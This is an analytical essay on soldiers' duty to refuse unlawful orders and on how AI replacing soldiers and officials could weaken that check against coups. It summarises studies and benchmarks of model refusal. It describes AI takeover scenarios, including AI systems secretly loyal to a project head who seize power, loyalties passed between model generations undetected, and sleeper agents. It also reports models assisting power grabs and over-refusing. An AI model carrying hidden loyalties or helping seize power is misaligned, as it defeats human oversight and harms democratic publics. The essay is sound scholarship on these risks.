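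Suppose most officers dislike a plot but each believes the rest support it. Anyone who resists alone risks prison or death, so each stays quiet, and the silence makes the plot look popular. Plotters try to create this impression early. They might seize a radio station and announce that the generals are with them, or call the generals to a meeting, declare that everyone has agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Mitchell Sutton's review.

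By the same logic, a single broadcast can stop a coup. In 1981, King Juan Carlos of Spain appeared on television in his military uniform and opposed an attempted coup. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the broadcast defeated the coup.

A determined minority can therefore seize power, but only while the majority stands aside. To govern, the plotters then need far more people to collect taxes, run the power stations and police the streets. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it. Soldiers also live among the people they govern, so they notice when a regime is unpopular.

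Sufficiently capable AI could weaken both constraints by replacing the officials and workers who withhold their cooperation and by changing the coordination game. Davidson estimates that plotters could succeed if 10 percent of automated forces were secretly loyal to them and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Making military AI stay neutral in a political dispute would therefore help whoever moved first, even though developers might think it the safest choice. Human officers also hesitate because they can't be sure what other officers will do. There would be much less of this uncertainty among copies of the same model with the same instructions.

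Singh's evidence is not a basis for estimating how likely a coup is in the United States, because it comes from human armies and coups are very rare in established democracies. But it explains why doubt about what others will do can protect a government. Officers who expect their colleagues to obey the Constitution have good reason not to join a plot.

### Rival forces as a safeguard

Rulers who fear their armies often build up a second armed force, such as a militia, to offset the first, a practice scholars call counterbalancing. De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) drew on data from many countries and sixteen case studies, and found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. This is mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist, rather than because it makes coordination between the forces harder. An earlier conference paper, summarized in Hamilton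 College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War*, found that counterbalancing also frequently provokes the coups it is meant to prevent.

Separate AI projects might protect a country in a similar way. De Bruin's findings suggest that a second project would help only if its people and systems had both a reason and permission to resist the first. Forethought also suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command, so that no single official could give orders to every system at once.

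Counterbalancing usually protects the ruler from the army, but in an AGI project the danger may come from the ruler. A presidential guard answers to the president, and so would a second AI project in the executive branch. A force that normally answers to someone else may not stay independent either. State governors usually command the National Guard, but in June 2025 President Trump took control of California's Guard over the governor's objection and sent troops to Los Angeles. An AI system that Congress or the states relied on to check the president would need stronger protection against a similar order.

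## The duty to refuse unlawful orders in the US military

Aschenbrenner counts on generals to refuse illegal orders if a president tries to misuse The Project. American military law gives that duty to privates as well as generals, but courts have kept it narrow. It works best against plainly monstrous orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, whereas an order to misuse an AI system would probably look like ordinary work.

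### Obedience and its limit

The Uniform Code of Military Justice is the criminal code that Congress wrote for the armed forces. Article 90 punishes service members who willfully disobey a superior officer's lawful command, and in wartime the punishment can be death. Article 92 punishes failure to obey other lawful orders and regulations.

Military courts presume that an order is lawful, and "a subordinate disobeys at his own peril", according to a decision quoted in Anthony Ghiotto's *(Un)lawful Orders* (2024). The defendant, who had refused an anthrax vaccine, received thirty days' confinement, a demotion to the lowest rank and a bad-conduct discharge. The presumption does not cover "a patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime", according to the Manual for Courts-Martial, as quoted by the free-speech group FIRE.

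A soldier who obeys an illegal order can be prosecuted too. The best-known case is Lieutenant William Calley's. His platoon killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968, and Calley said he had been following his captain's orders. The military judge told the jury that obedience excuses a soldier unless he knew the order was unlawful or a man of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The jury convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the test was unfair to soldiers of less than ordinary intelligence. The Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in 1973. The judge who wrote the lead opinion reasoned that even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam must have known he could not kill those people.

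An order that fails this test is manifestly unlawful. The rules on obeying and refusing fit together roughly as follows.

| Order | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offense | An offense |
| Unlawful, but not obviously so | A defense, unless the soldier knew | No offense, if a military judge later finds the order unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | No defense | No offense |

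When an order's legality is doubtful, the law favors obedience. A soldier who obeys is fairly safe from punishment even if the order turns out to be illegal, while one who refuses has to hope that a judge will agree, perhaps a year later, that it was unlawful.

### Which illegality counts

In October 1995, Michael New, an Army medic stationed in Germany, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia. He argued that the uniform was unauthorized and that the deployment was illegal because President Clinton had not obtained the congressional approval that New thought the law required. A court-martial convicted him and gave him a bad-conduct discharge.

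The conviction ended New's career, and the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld it in 2001. The court held that the military judge, rather than the jury, decides whether an order was lawful. It also treated the legality of the deployment as a political question, which courts leave to the president and Congress, so it did not decide whether New was right about the deployment. A federal appeals court let the conviction stand in 2006, also without deciding that question.

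The courts had been just as strict with Yolanda Huet-Vaughn, an Army Reserve doctor who left her unit rather than serve in the 1991 Gulf War. Ghiotto quotes the 1995 ruling in her case, which limited the duty to disobey to orders to commit "a positive act that constitutes a crime" and is unlawful beyond rational doubt. Deploying to a war zone is not a crime, even if the president should have sought Congress's approval first.

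In a November 2025 column in the Deccan Herald, a former military lawyer who served in Iraq defends this division with two examples. In the first, a pilot hears that insurgents are hiding in a farmhouse and worries about civilians inside. Ground command replies that a lawyer has reviewed the strike and that the pilot may proceed. In the second, a company commander tells a platoon leader to kill a captured bomb-maker. The column argues that the platoon leader must refuse, but that the pilot should drop the bomb because someone with more information has made a good-faith judgment.

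The column applies the same reasoning to the Trump administration's strikes on suspected drug boats. It describes the campaign as almost certainly illegal, but under its reasoning a pilot is not expected to work out whether Congress has authorized it. After the Second World War, a Nuremberg tribunal likewise placed criminal responsibility for starting an aggressive war at some level above the common soldier. A pilot who sees children on a boat may still have to hold fire, regardless of the intelligence reports.

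### An order inside an AGI project

These rules would be of little help to someone inside an AGI project. If a president ordered The Project to disable Chinese data centers without consulting Congress, an officer who refused because they thought this was an unauthorized act of war would probably lose in court for the same reason New did.

Misuse at home would be harder to recognize. Suppose the project's head tells one team to collect social media posts, another to write criteria for spotting foreign influence, and a third to run the model over the results. If the criteria mostly pick out the president's critics, only the second team could easily notice. The other two have received an order much like the pilot's, with a plausible purpose and an assurance that lawyers have approved it. An order to slant the model's briefings to Congress might reach a technician as a request to fine-tune the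 model on new examples. The technician would have trouble saying what crime the order involved, and it might not involve one.

Many of the project's staff might also be civilians. Most civilians do not risk a court-martial if they refuse an order, so they can quit. But resigning removes the objector from the project and leaves the order in force. Federal law lets service members take their doubts to an inspector general or a member of Congress, but few of these officials would have access to a highly classified program.

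### The lawyers officers ask

An officer who doubts that an order is lawful normally asks a judge advocate, a uniformed lawyer who advises commanders. In February 2025, soon after taking office, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said he wanted sound constitutional advice from lawyers who would not be roadblocks to the president's orders. Civilian leaders are entitled to choose their senior advisers, and Hegseth had long complained that military lawyers restricted soldiers too much in combat.

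Some former military lawyers formed a group that month to protest, and later accused him of dismantling the military's legal guardrails. They worried mainly about lower-ranking lawyers, who had just seen what could happen to people with a reputation for saying no. Congress has forbidden Pentagon officials to interfere with the independent legal advice of the services' top lawyers, but the law does not protect those lawyers' jobs.

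The boat strikes are the best evidence so far about legal advice after the removals. According to the Deccan Herald column, the senior lawyer at Southern Command, which runs operations in South America, apparently disapproved of the strikes. More senior officials overruled that lawyer, including some at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch. The command's head, Admiral Alvin Holsey, had reportedly raised concerns too, and decided in October 2025 to step down. So at least one military lawyer was willing to object months after the removals. The objection did not stop the strikes, but a Justice Department opinion could have overridden the old legal leadership just as easily.

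Ghiotto, who spent twelve years as an active-duty judge advocate, described the weakness before Hegseth took office. He thinks judge advocates once formed a semi-independent group that gave candid advice, but now work more like a company's in-house lawyers, with careers that depend on the commanders they advise. They also often lack the full facts. The removals probably made this worse, though nobody can count the warnings lawyers withheld.

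### The lawmakers' video

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies released a 90-second video addressed to people in those services. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?* quotes Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, as saying, "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders." The speakers also said that troops must refuse such orders, and promised troops their support.

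President Trump called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" and shared a post that called for hanging the lawmakers. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who organized the group, said threats then flooded her office. The Justice Department sought criminal charges, but on 10 February 2026 a Washington grand jury declined to indict any of the six, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth 'Ragdolled' In Court As Lawmaker Calls Him 'Unfit to Lead'*.

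Hegseth pursued Kelly separately because Kelly, as a military retiree, remains subject to military law. In January 2026 he censured Kelly and began proceedings that could lower his retirement rank and pension. Kelly sued. On 12 February, Judge Richard Leon, a George W. Bush appointee, blocked the punishment while the case continued, writing that the defendants had "trampled on Senator Kelly's First Amendment freedoms" (Michigan Public, 2026). Hegseth replied online that "Sedition is sedition". The government appealed later that month (OPB, *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment*, 2026).

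Leon's injunction had so far protected Kelly's rank and pension when three appeals judges heard the case on 7 May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reported that two judges seemed likely to side with Kelly and the third, Karen Henderson, appeared sympathetic to the government. The government argued that Kelly had encouraged troops to disobey lawful orders. Its best evidence was his remark at a press conference on 1 December about trying "to head something off at the pass". The government's lawyer agreed with Henderson that Kelly meant the deployment of the National Guard to American cities. Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon's Empty Case Against Mark Kelly* points out that troops had gone to Los Angeles in June and to four more cities by 10 October, so there was nothing left to head off.

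The lawmakers did not name any order they considered illegal. This helped them in court, since inciting disobedience to an unspecified order is hard to prove. It also made the video less useful to soldiers. As the Deccan Herald column notes, soldiers already learn in training that they must refuse illegal orders. They need to know which orders are illegal. If the six had named the boat strikes, they would have given clearer guidance but taken a much greater legal risk. They would also have been urging pilots to judge the legality of a whole campaign, which courts have not let soldiers do.

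The most telling refusal in the affair may have come from a civilian, Navy Secretary John Phelan. Just Security recounts reports that Hegseth told Phelan to ignore Leon's ruling and punish Kelly anyway, and that Phelan refused. He later lost his job. Just Security is fiercely critical of Hegseth, and there may have been other reasons for the firing. But if the reports are accurate, Phelan acted as an internal check is supposed to in theory. He could cite a court order, which few people in a classified project could do, and he still had no protection from dismissal.

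### Soldiers as the final check

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that presidents have absolute immunity from criminal prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for all other official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that a president who ordered SEAL Team 6, a Navy commando unit, to assassinate a political rival would be immune.

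Ghiotto builds his article around that example. Immunity protects the president from prison but does not make the order lawful, so everyone who receives it still has a duty to refuse. He counts at least three people between the president and the killing, any of whom could refuse. He therefore thinks the military should be "the final check" on such a president.

Ghiotto doubts that the duty to refuse would work against a president who wanted to use the military against a rival. The president could first invoke the Insurrection Act, which allows troops to be used inside the country, declare the rival the cause of an insurgency, and get a supporting opinion from government lawyers. The order would then reach the first general with what Ghiotto calls a "gloss of lawfulness". That general is not a lawyer, has spent a career in an institution that rewards prompt obedience, and could be court-martialed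 either for obeying an unlawful order or for refusing a lawful one. Ghiotto fears that the military could end up leading a presidential coup instead of stopping one.

A president can remove much of the fear of prosecution that should make subordinates, who lack his immunity, careful. The Deccan Herald column cites the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith's description of the Justice Department's memo on the boat strikes as a "golden shield" for people who act within it. Presidents can also pardon soldiers, as Trump did in 2019 for Clint Lorance, an Army lieutenant serving a nineteen-year sentence for murder after he ordered his men to fire on unarmed Afghans. A modern president can promise subordinates that they won't serve a prison term, while Andrew Johnson could only offer to serve Grant's for him.

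Relying on officers in this way worries people who care about civilian control. An officer who may decide which orders are legal can block a president for political reasons and call them legal reasons. Some officers already don't clearly distinguish illegal orders from unwise ones, as the 2013 survey of high-level veterans showed. The Deccan Herald column also objects that nobody can fight a war if every soldier acts as an independent legal check on every order.

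This objection is weak against refusals in plain cases. A commando who refuses to murder a candidate is following a law that civilians made, and no reasonable theory of civilian control requires the murder. The objection is much stronger in doubtful cases, and Ghiotto's own evidence supports it, since he thinks officers and their lawyers are poorly equipped to judge them. He proposes remedies including more independent military lawyers and legislation to remove the appearance of lawfulness from such orders, which would help officers without requiring them to become constitutional scholars. Orders to misuse an AGI project would mostly be doubtful cases, so the final check Aschenbrenner relies on would be weakest against them.

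### A proposal to widen the right

In *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026), Ellen Nohle, a legal adviser on the laws of war, thinks the law should give soldiers more freedom to refuse orders. She groups the limits on a government's use of force by the values they protect. The ban on aggressive war protects peace, the requirement that some military action be decided collectively protects democracy, and rules against atrocities protect human dignity. Soldiers may currently refuse orders mainly on grounds of dignity, so the president can break the other limits and soldiers are still legally bound to obey.

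She wants soldiers to have a right, enforceable in court, to refuse any order they honestly and reasonably believe exceeds the legal powers of the person giving it. Her examples include the seizure of Venezuela's president in January 2026 and Trump's threats to take over Greenland, which belongs to a NATO ally.

Nohle answers the worry about civilian control by arguing that obedience serves democracy only while commanders respect the conditions the public has set through law. Soldiers who appeal to those laws, she argues, strengthen public control over force. She doubts that armies would fall apart, because research suggests that soldiers fight mostly out of loyalty to their comrades and that people tend to obey even when no law requires it.

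Her answer is persuasive in principle, but it depends on courts being willing to rule on whether a war or deployment is legal. They declined in New's case, and a right to refuse gives soldiers little protection if the judge won't hear their reason for refusing. Soldiers would also disagree in good faith. Under Nohle's rule, some pilots might reasonably have refused to bomb Libya in 2011 while others flew. A safer version might let a soldier ask a judge outside the chain of command for a quick ruling before deciding whether to obey. The research on obedience also suggests that few soldiers would use the new right.

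In an AGI project, her reform would mainly help the officer whom the president orders to attack Chinese data centers without a vote. It would help the technician with the fine-tuning request much less, because a right to refuse isn't useful until the technician knows what the new examples are for.

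## Refusal when AI systems replace soldiers and officials

Aschenbrenner counts on generals to refuse illegal orders, but he also expects AI to take over most of the work that gives people a chance to refuse. A footnote in his *Situational Awareness* describes a chief executive who could stage a coup without employees. If automation makes that possible, it can also let a president act without generals.

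He could reply that labs will automate before armies do, so generals would keep their power to refuse for some years after researchers had lost theirs. But he expects vast numbers of superintelligent AI systems to be running the armed forces and the economy soon, so generals would not keep that power for long. He also points out that the US military could already seize power "if it wanted to", but a great many people would have to agree to that, and automation would replace most of them.

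Refusal can still check a leader if enough people stay in posts the leader cannot do without and know enough about their orders to recognize a bad one. It can also do so if the AI systems that replace soldiers and officials refuse unlawful orders, as Aschenbrenner suggested to Patel when he proposed AI that follows the constitution. But an AI system's refusal would do little to constrain a leader who could retrain the system or swap it for a more obedient one.

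### How a leader could need fewer people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can all refuse to help. It describes three ways a leader could become less dependent on other people if AI surpassed top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

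An AI system has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or a small group over the law and institutions. Soldiers can withdraw their loyalty, so a leader has to keep earning it. A leader who replaced them with singularly loyal machines would not need to win anyone over before a coup. After the coup, strikes would achieve less because AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could eventually discard even the people who had helped.

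If an AI system is secretly loyal to plotters, the people who test, buy and deploy it help the plot without knowing. Hadshar and Davidson also feared secret loyalty in a merged AI project. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects the most likely to build it in, especially once AI has replaced their researchers. Each generation of AI could then pass the loyalty on to the next without any human taking part. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their aims until they can act on them, but Forethought judged in 2025 that this deception was still basic and easy to discover.

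A small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems would need fewer human experts, and anyone who tried to expose or resist the group would have weaker tools.

A fictional scenario in the paper combines these dangers. In 2030 the US government gathers frontier AI development into "Project Prometheus" and gives its head, Dr. Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, so he has these systems make all later ones secretly loyal to him. No outside organization is advanced enough to detect this loyalty, and the military deploys the systems widely. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves's robots surround the White House and he declares himself head of state.

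Project Prometheus formally has the chain of command Aschenbrenner wants, with an elected president at the top and generals below. The generals in the story are willing to resist, but they have no troops who will listen to them. Reeves tries to restrain a president he considers dangerous, much as Schlesinger reportedly did in 1974, but Schlesinger had to rely on officers who could have ignored him.

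This argument rests on assumed capabilities rather than experiments. The authors say that all three dangers require AI far more advanced than the systems of April 2025, and that both kinds of loyalty matter most after governments and militaries have deployed AI widely. Nobody has measured how few people a leader with such AI would need. The scenario also assumes that methods for hiding loyalties outpace methods for detecting them, which the authors concede may not happen. But the argument does not require a fully automated army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the forces did not intervene.

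### Obeying both the law and the president

A leader might gain control of AI soldiers openly. In another of Forethought's scenarios, military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers while tensions with a rival power are rising. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander in chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't clearly specify which comes first.

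This works in ordinary operations, because the president's orders are lawful and the robots can follow both rules. Tests based on those operations would not reveal a problem. But if the president orders something illegal, the robots' instructions don't specify which rule takes priority, so their behavior depends on accidents, such as which rule came up more often in training or how the president worded the order. Forethought expects them to carry out some illegal orders, including ones that could enable a coup.

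Human officers also owe obedience to both the president and the law, but military law puts the law first by requiring them to obey only lawful orders. Developers could give machines the same rule. Applying it would be harder, because the president, Congress and the courts may disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis. If the machines accept the opinion of the president's lawyers as the law, they are in effect putting the president first.

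Whose instructions AI systems put first is also a political choice, and a president could win the fight over it. In a Forethought scenario, a popular president openly demands that AI throughout the executive branch put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but AI takes over their work, and the courts, under pressure, let the plan proceed. Mass resignations, which slow a president down in a human bureaucracy, would here speed up the replacement of officials by AI.

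### How far the military has automated

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The policy does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean much less than a person approving each shot. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked in a June letter whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that works on these weapons, had any staff dedicated to limiting harm to civilians.

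The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for that office for fiscal year 2027, up from roughly $226 million, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. With related budget lines, the request for drones and defenses against them came to almost $74 billion. In July, Hegseth put most of the services' unmanned vehicle programs under a single manager, who answers to the deputy secretary of defense, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

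Hegseth also wants a single headquarters for autonomous warfare. In April he told Congress to expect a "sub-unified" command, which would sit beneath an existing combatant command. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that by 30 September he was proposing a full combatant command, the military's twelfth. A 30 November memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), who obtained the memo for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of a first permanent commander by 7 January 2027.

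The Autonomous Warfare Command needs authorization from Congress, and Pentagon officials have until the end of December to consult Congress about the command's proposed powers, including the power to buy equipment. But Vincent notes that under the memo, if legislation does not come, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegating powers he already has would be lawful, and it would let much of the work go ahead before Congress decided whether one headquarters should both buy autonomous weapons and command them.

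Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and suggests two ways to arrange this. In the first, junior officers would each command a small group of weapons, so a general could reach a large force only through human subordinates. In the second, orders to a large force would require approval from several people, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful ones. The new command could fit either design. It would bring scattered programs together, but Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component. These components could keep several commanders between the top officer and the machines.

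Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that AI weapons should never fire on citizens at home, so that only human soldiers could put down an uprising. This would protect protesters, but it would also keep law-abiding AI weapons neutral during a coup, which Davidson himself estimates would help the plotters.

AI is also moving into the planning that comes before an order. A Pentagon project called Agent Network is to develop semi-autonomous AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", according to a January 2026 memo quoted by Breaking Defense. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the military's definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that selects targets and directs force, which Ukraine and Russia already use in the field. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues for automation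 on the grounds of speed. It describes the traditional command staff as a 200-year-old Napoleonic model and proposes smaller staffs that rely on AI. Smaller staffs may well decide faster, but they leave fewer officers who have seen the whole plan and might object to it.

The remaining officers would get much of their information from AI systems. Walker-Munro argues in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that the duty to disobey still applies to orders involving autonomous systems, but that soldiers need reasonable ways to check the information those systems provide, such as satellite images or observers on the ground. An officer who cannot check whether a house contains fighters or a family has no basis for refusing an order to bomb it.

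Civilian oversight could change in a similar way. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes an October plan to have AI help manage the classification of military information. The Pentagon calls its current procedures dysfunctional, and human classifiers are slow. But classifiers' decisions affect what Congress and the public can read. A clerk who notices that a document is secret only because it is embarrassing can complain to an inspector general. For that check to continue, an automated system would have to report such documents too.

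### AI that refuses illegal orders

If AI systems replace people in the chain of command, they could be given the same duty to refuse unlawful orders. The best-developed version of this idea comes from O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*. They argue that AI agents able to do computer-based tasks as well as human experts should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse to break it for anyone. They consider this most important where the stakes are high, as in government.

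Refusal by an AI system has some advantages over refusal by a person. A soldier who refuses an order risks prison, and a president can offer a pardon to one who obeys. Neither should influence an AI system that has no career to protect. The system could also know far more law than the generals Ghiotto worries about. And if every copy of the system refuses, the president cannot simply give the order to the next officer in line.

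In 2021, Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* proposed "robot rules of engagement", under which an order passes through several independent systems that each check one thing. One system might verify the target, while another weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. The machine would also check for human failings such as revenge or self-preservation, and if it found any, it could reject the order even if the order complied with the laws of war. The paper's most extreme case is a machine that refuses to launch nuclear weapons.

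Simple versions of these checks already exist. Harvard's Belfer Center describes automated warning systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites. The pause lets a human reconsider the attack, which is much less controversial than letting a machine make the final decision.

### Objections to machine refusal

*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) objects to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do. The rules permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but do not oblige them to, so a soldier can spare an enemy he could lawfully shoot. A weapon ordered to attack every lawful target would spare none of them, so it might kill more people than a human soldier would, even if it obeyed the law perfectly.

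The same objection applies to an AGI project. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI system that replaces senior engineers follows any legal instruction. It would even build a hidden loyalty into its successor if told to, because no law forbids that. A human engineer might have refused out of conscience. Developers could add ethical rules to the legal ones, but they would have to decide whose ethics to use.

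Existing law is difficult to apply to AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many legal rules depend on a person's intent, a concept that does not transfer easily to software. Scale is another problem, because some acts are harmless when one person does them but dangerous when AI does them on a huge scale. An official who reads one citizen's public posts breaks no law. It might also be legal for an AI system to read everyone's posts, in which case the system would have no legal ground to refuse.

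Mistaken refusals could cost lives. Grimal and Pollard compare their proposal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose when a pilot has raised it too far. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet. An air defense system that wrongly refused to fire during a missile attack could do even more damage, and an enemy who learned what triggers a refusal could cause one deliberately. The always/never dilemma of nuclear weapons, which must always work when ordered and never otherwise, would then apply to every automated weapon.

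The democratic objection to machine refusal depends on what the machine refuses. Civilian control lets elected leaders make unwise decisions, so a machine should not block a lawful order because it detects that the president wants revenge. Grimal and Pollard's proposal goes too far on this point. Law-following AI is easier to defend because elected legislators wrote the laws it follows. But someone has to interpret those laws, and if the machine's interpretation overrides the president's when the law is unclear, its developers gain a veto that voters did not give them.

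Holland Michel raises a different worry in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*. A commander whose weapon blocks every illegal order has not chosen to follow the law, and he thinks the commander is neither complying with it nor breaking it. This matters for judging the commander's character and responsibility, but much less to the people an illegal order would have killed. The practical danger is that commanders might stop checking their orders because they expect the machine to do it, leaving nobody to catch its mistakes.

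A sensible compromise would have the machine refuse only manifestly unlawful orders and send doubtful ones to a person outside the chain of command, such as a judge. Like the quick ruling that could help human soldiers, this has the weakness that courts have avoided deciding whether a deployment is legal. It would also be too slow for missile defense, but a day's delay would usually do little harm for surveillance, arrests or changes to an AI system's training.

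The field is young. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes a meeting of more than forty scholars in August 2025 and is not meant to state a consensus.

### What current models refuse

Tests of existing models give the best evidence on whether machine refusal could work. The most encouraging result comes from an experiment reported in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), in which researchers gave eight language models 322 prompts asking for help violating the laws of war, such as advice on how to target civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98 percent. The prompts did not disguise the crime, so they resemble the order to shoot prisoners more than the order to fine-tune a model on some new examples. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes that real conflicts also contain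 grey zones, and tests models on a series of decisions instead of single prompts.

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and found no link between how often a model refused and how well it followed the law when it answered. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 4.4 percent. No model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, although those scenarios were as violent as the others. This pattern suggests that developers had trained the models to avoid certain sensitive topics rather than to recognize unlawful force.

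The test that most closely resembles a coup is *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, October 2026). It gave 12 American and 12 Chinese models 576 requests for help with shifting power, in settings from workplaces to governments. It also included 192 requests that models tend to refuse for other reasons. Another AI model graded the answers and counted partial help as help.

| Request | Average refusal rate |
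|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| The user takes power from an individual | 13.8% |
| The user takes power from a whole society | 41.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs more often than the other two kinds of power-shifting request, so they seem to detect something objectionable in them. Yet on average they gave at least some help with nearly six in ten requests to take power from a society. Not every such answer is a failure, because the requests did not specify a method and a person can win power over a society by winning an election. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and sent only single messages, so models might handle these requests better in normal use.

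The spread between models may matter more than the average, because a president who disliked one model's refusals could buy another. Refusal rates for power-shifting requests ranged from about 1 percent for the most compliant model to 35 percent for the strictest.

When Martorell and colleagues also rewrote the requests to come from an AI agent instead of a person, the odds that a model would refuse to help with a power grab roughly doubled. This is mildly reassuring, because AI systems in an automated chain of command would receive most of their orders from other AI systems. But the experiment did not imitate the official channels that would give those orders authority in a real military network.

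Officials also write for the public, and a leader might want AI to write propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) used more than 2,100 real information operations linked to authoritarian governments to test whether 17 models would help with similar ones. Most models helped at least some of the time, and some added invented details that made the output more harmful than the original claim.

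Models can also be too obedient to rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help with breaking rules that were unjust, absurd, or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. This figure is not directly comparable with PowerBench's because the requests were different. But together the two studies suggest that AI could help someone take power and then refuse to help citizens evade the new ruler's decrees.

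### Who can retrain the system

All these tests measure models as their developers trained them, and whoever controls the training can change the results. A president who fires an officer for refusing an order has to find another who will obey, and the fired officer can talk to Congress. Retraining an AI system that refuses would change every copy at once, and there would be no dismissed officer to testify.

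NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum on military AI, already gives the government a say over changes to what a vendor's model refuses to do. A vendor that discovered its model was helping with illegal surveillance would need the government's permission to make it refuse.

Forethought recommends making it harder to change a model secretly. Developers could record a digital fingerprint of a model right after training and keep copies in several places, so that others could check whether anyone had altered it. Different human teams could control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but expects that some would-be usurpers are opportunists who would not try to seize power if doing so took visible effort.

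A fingerprint shows that a model has changed but not whether the change is dangerous, and developers often update their models for good reasons. Someone would have to test each new version before the government used it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before AI agents receive government power, it is essential to verify that they will obey the law even when told not to. They are right about the timing, but the tester also has to be independent. In a classified project, the people with access to the model would normally work for the executive branch, so the president's appointees would be certifying a safeguard meant to constrain the president.

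## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, and within a week the government had excluded it from defense work. The dispute is the best test so far of whether a private lab can limit how the chain of command uses its model. Anthropic kept its limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer. Two federal courts have disagreed about whether the government broke the law.

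### From contract to blacklist

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might choose a target and launch a strike with no person involved. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon had not regarded these limits as a security risk. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

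That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked for an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose without further limits from the vendor. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put the clause in every department contract for AI services.

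The talks stayed cordial in private, with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanging emails and draft wording from December to March. Public statements were sharper. Amodei published an essay in January that called for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, and news reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

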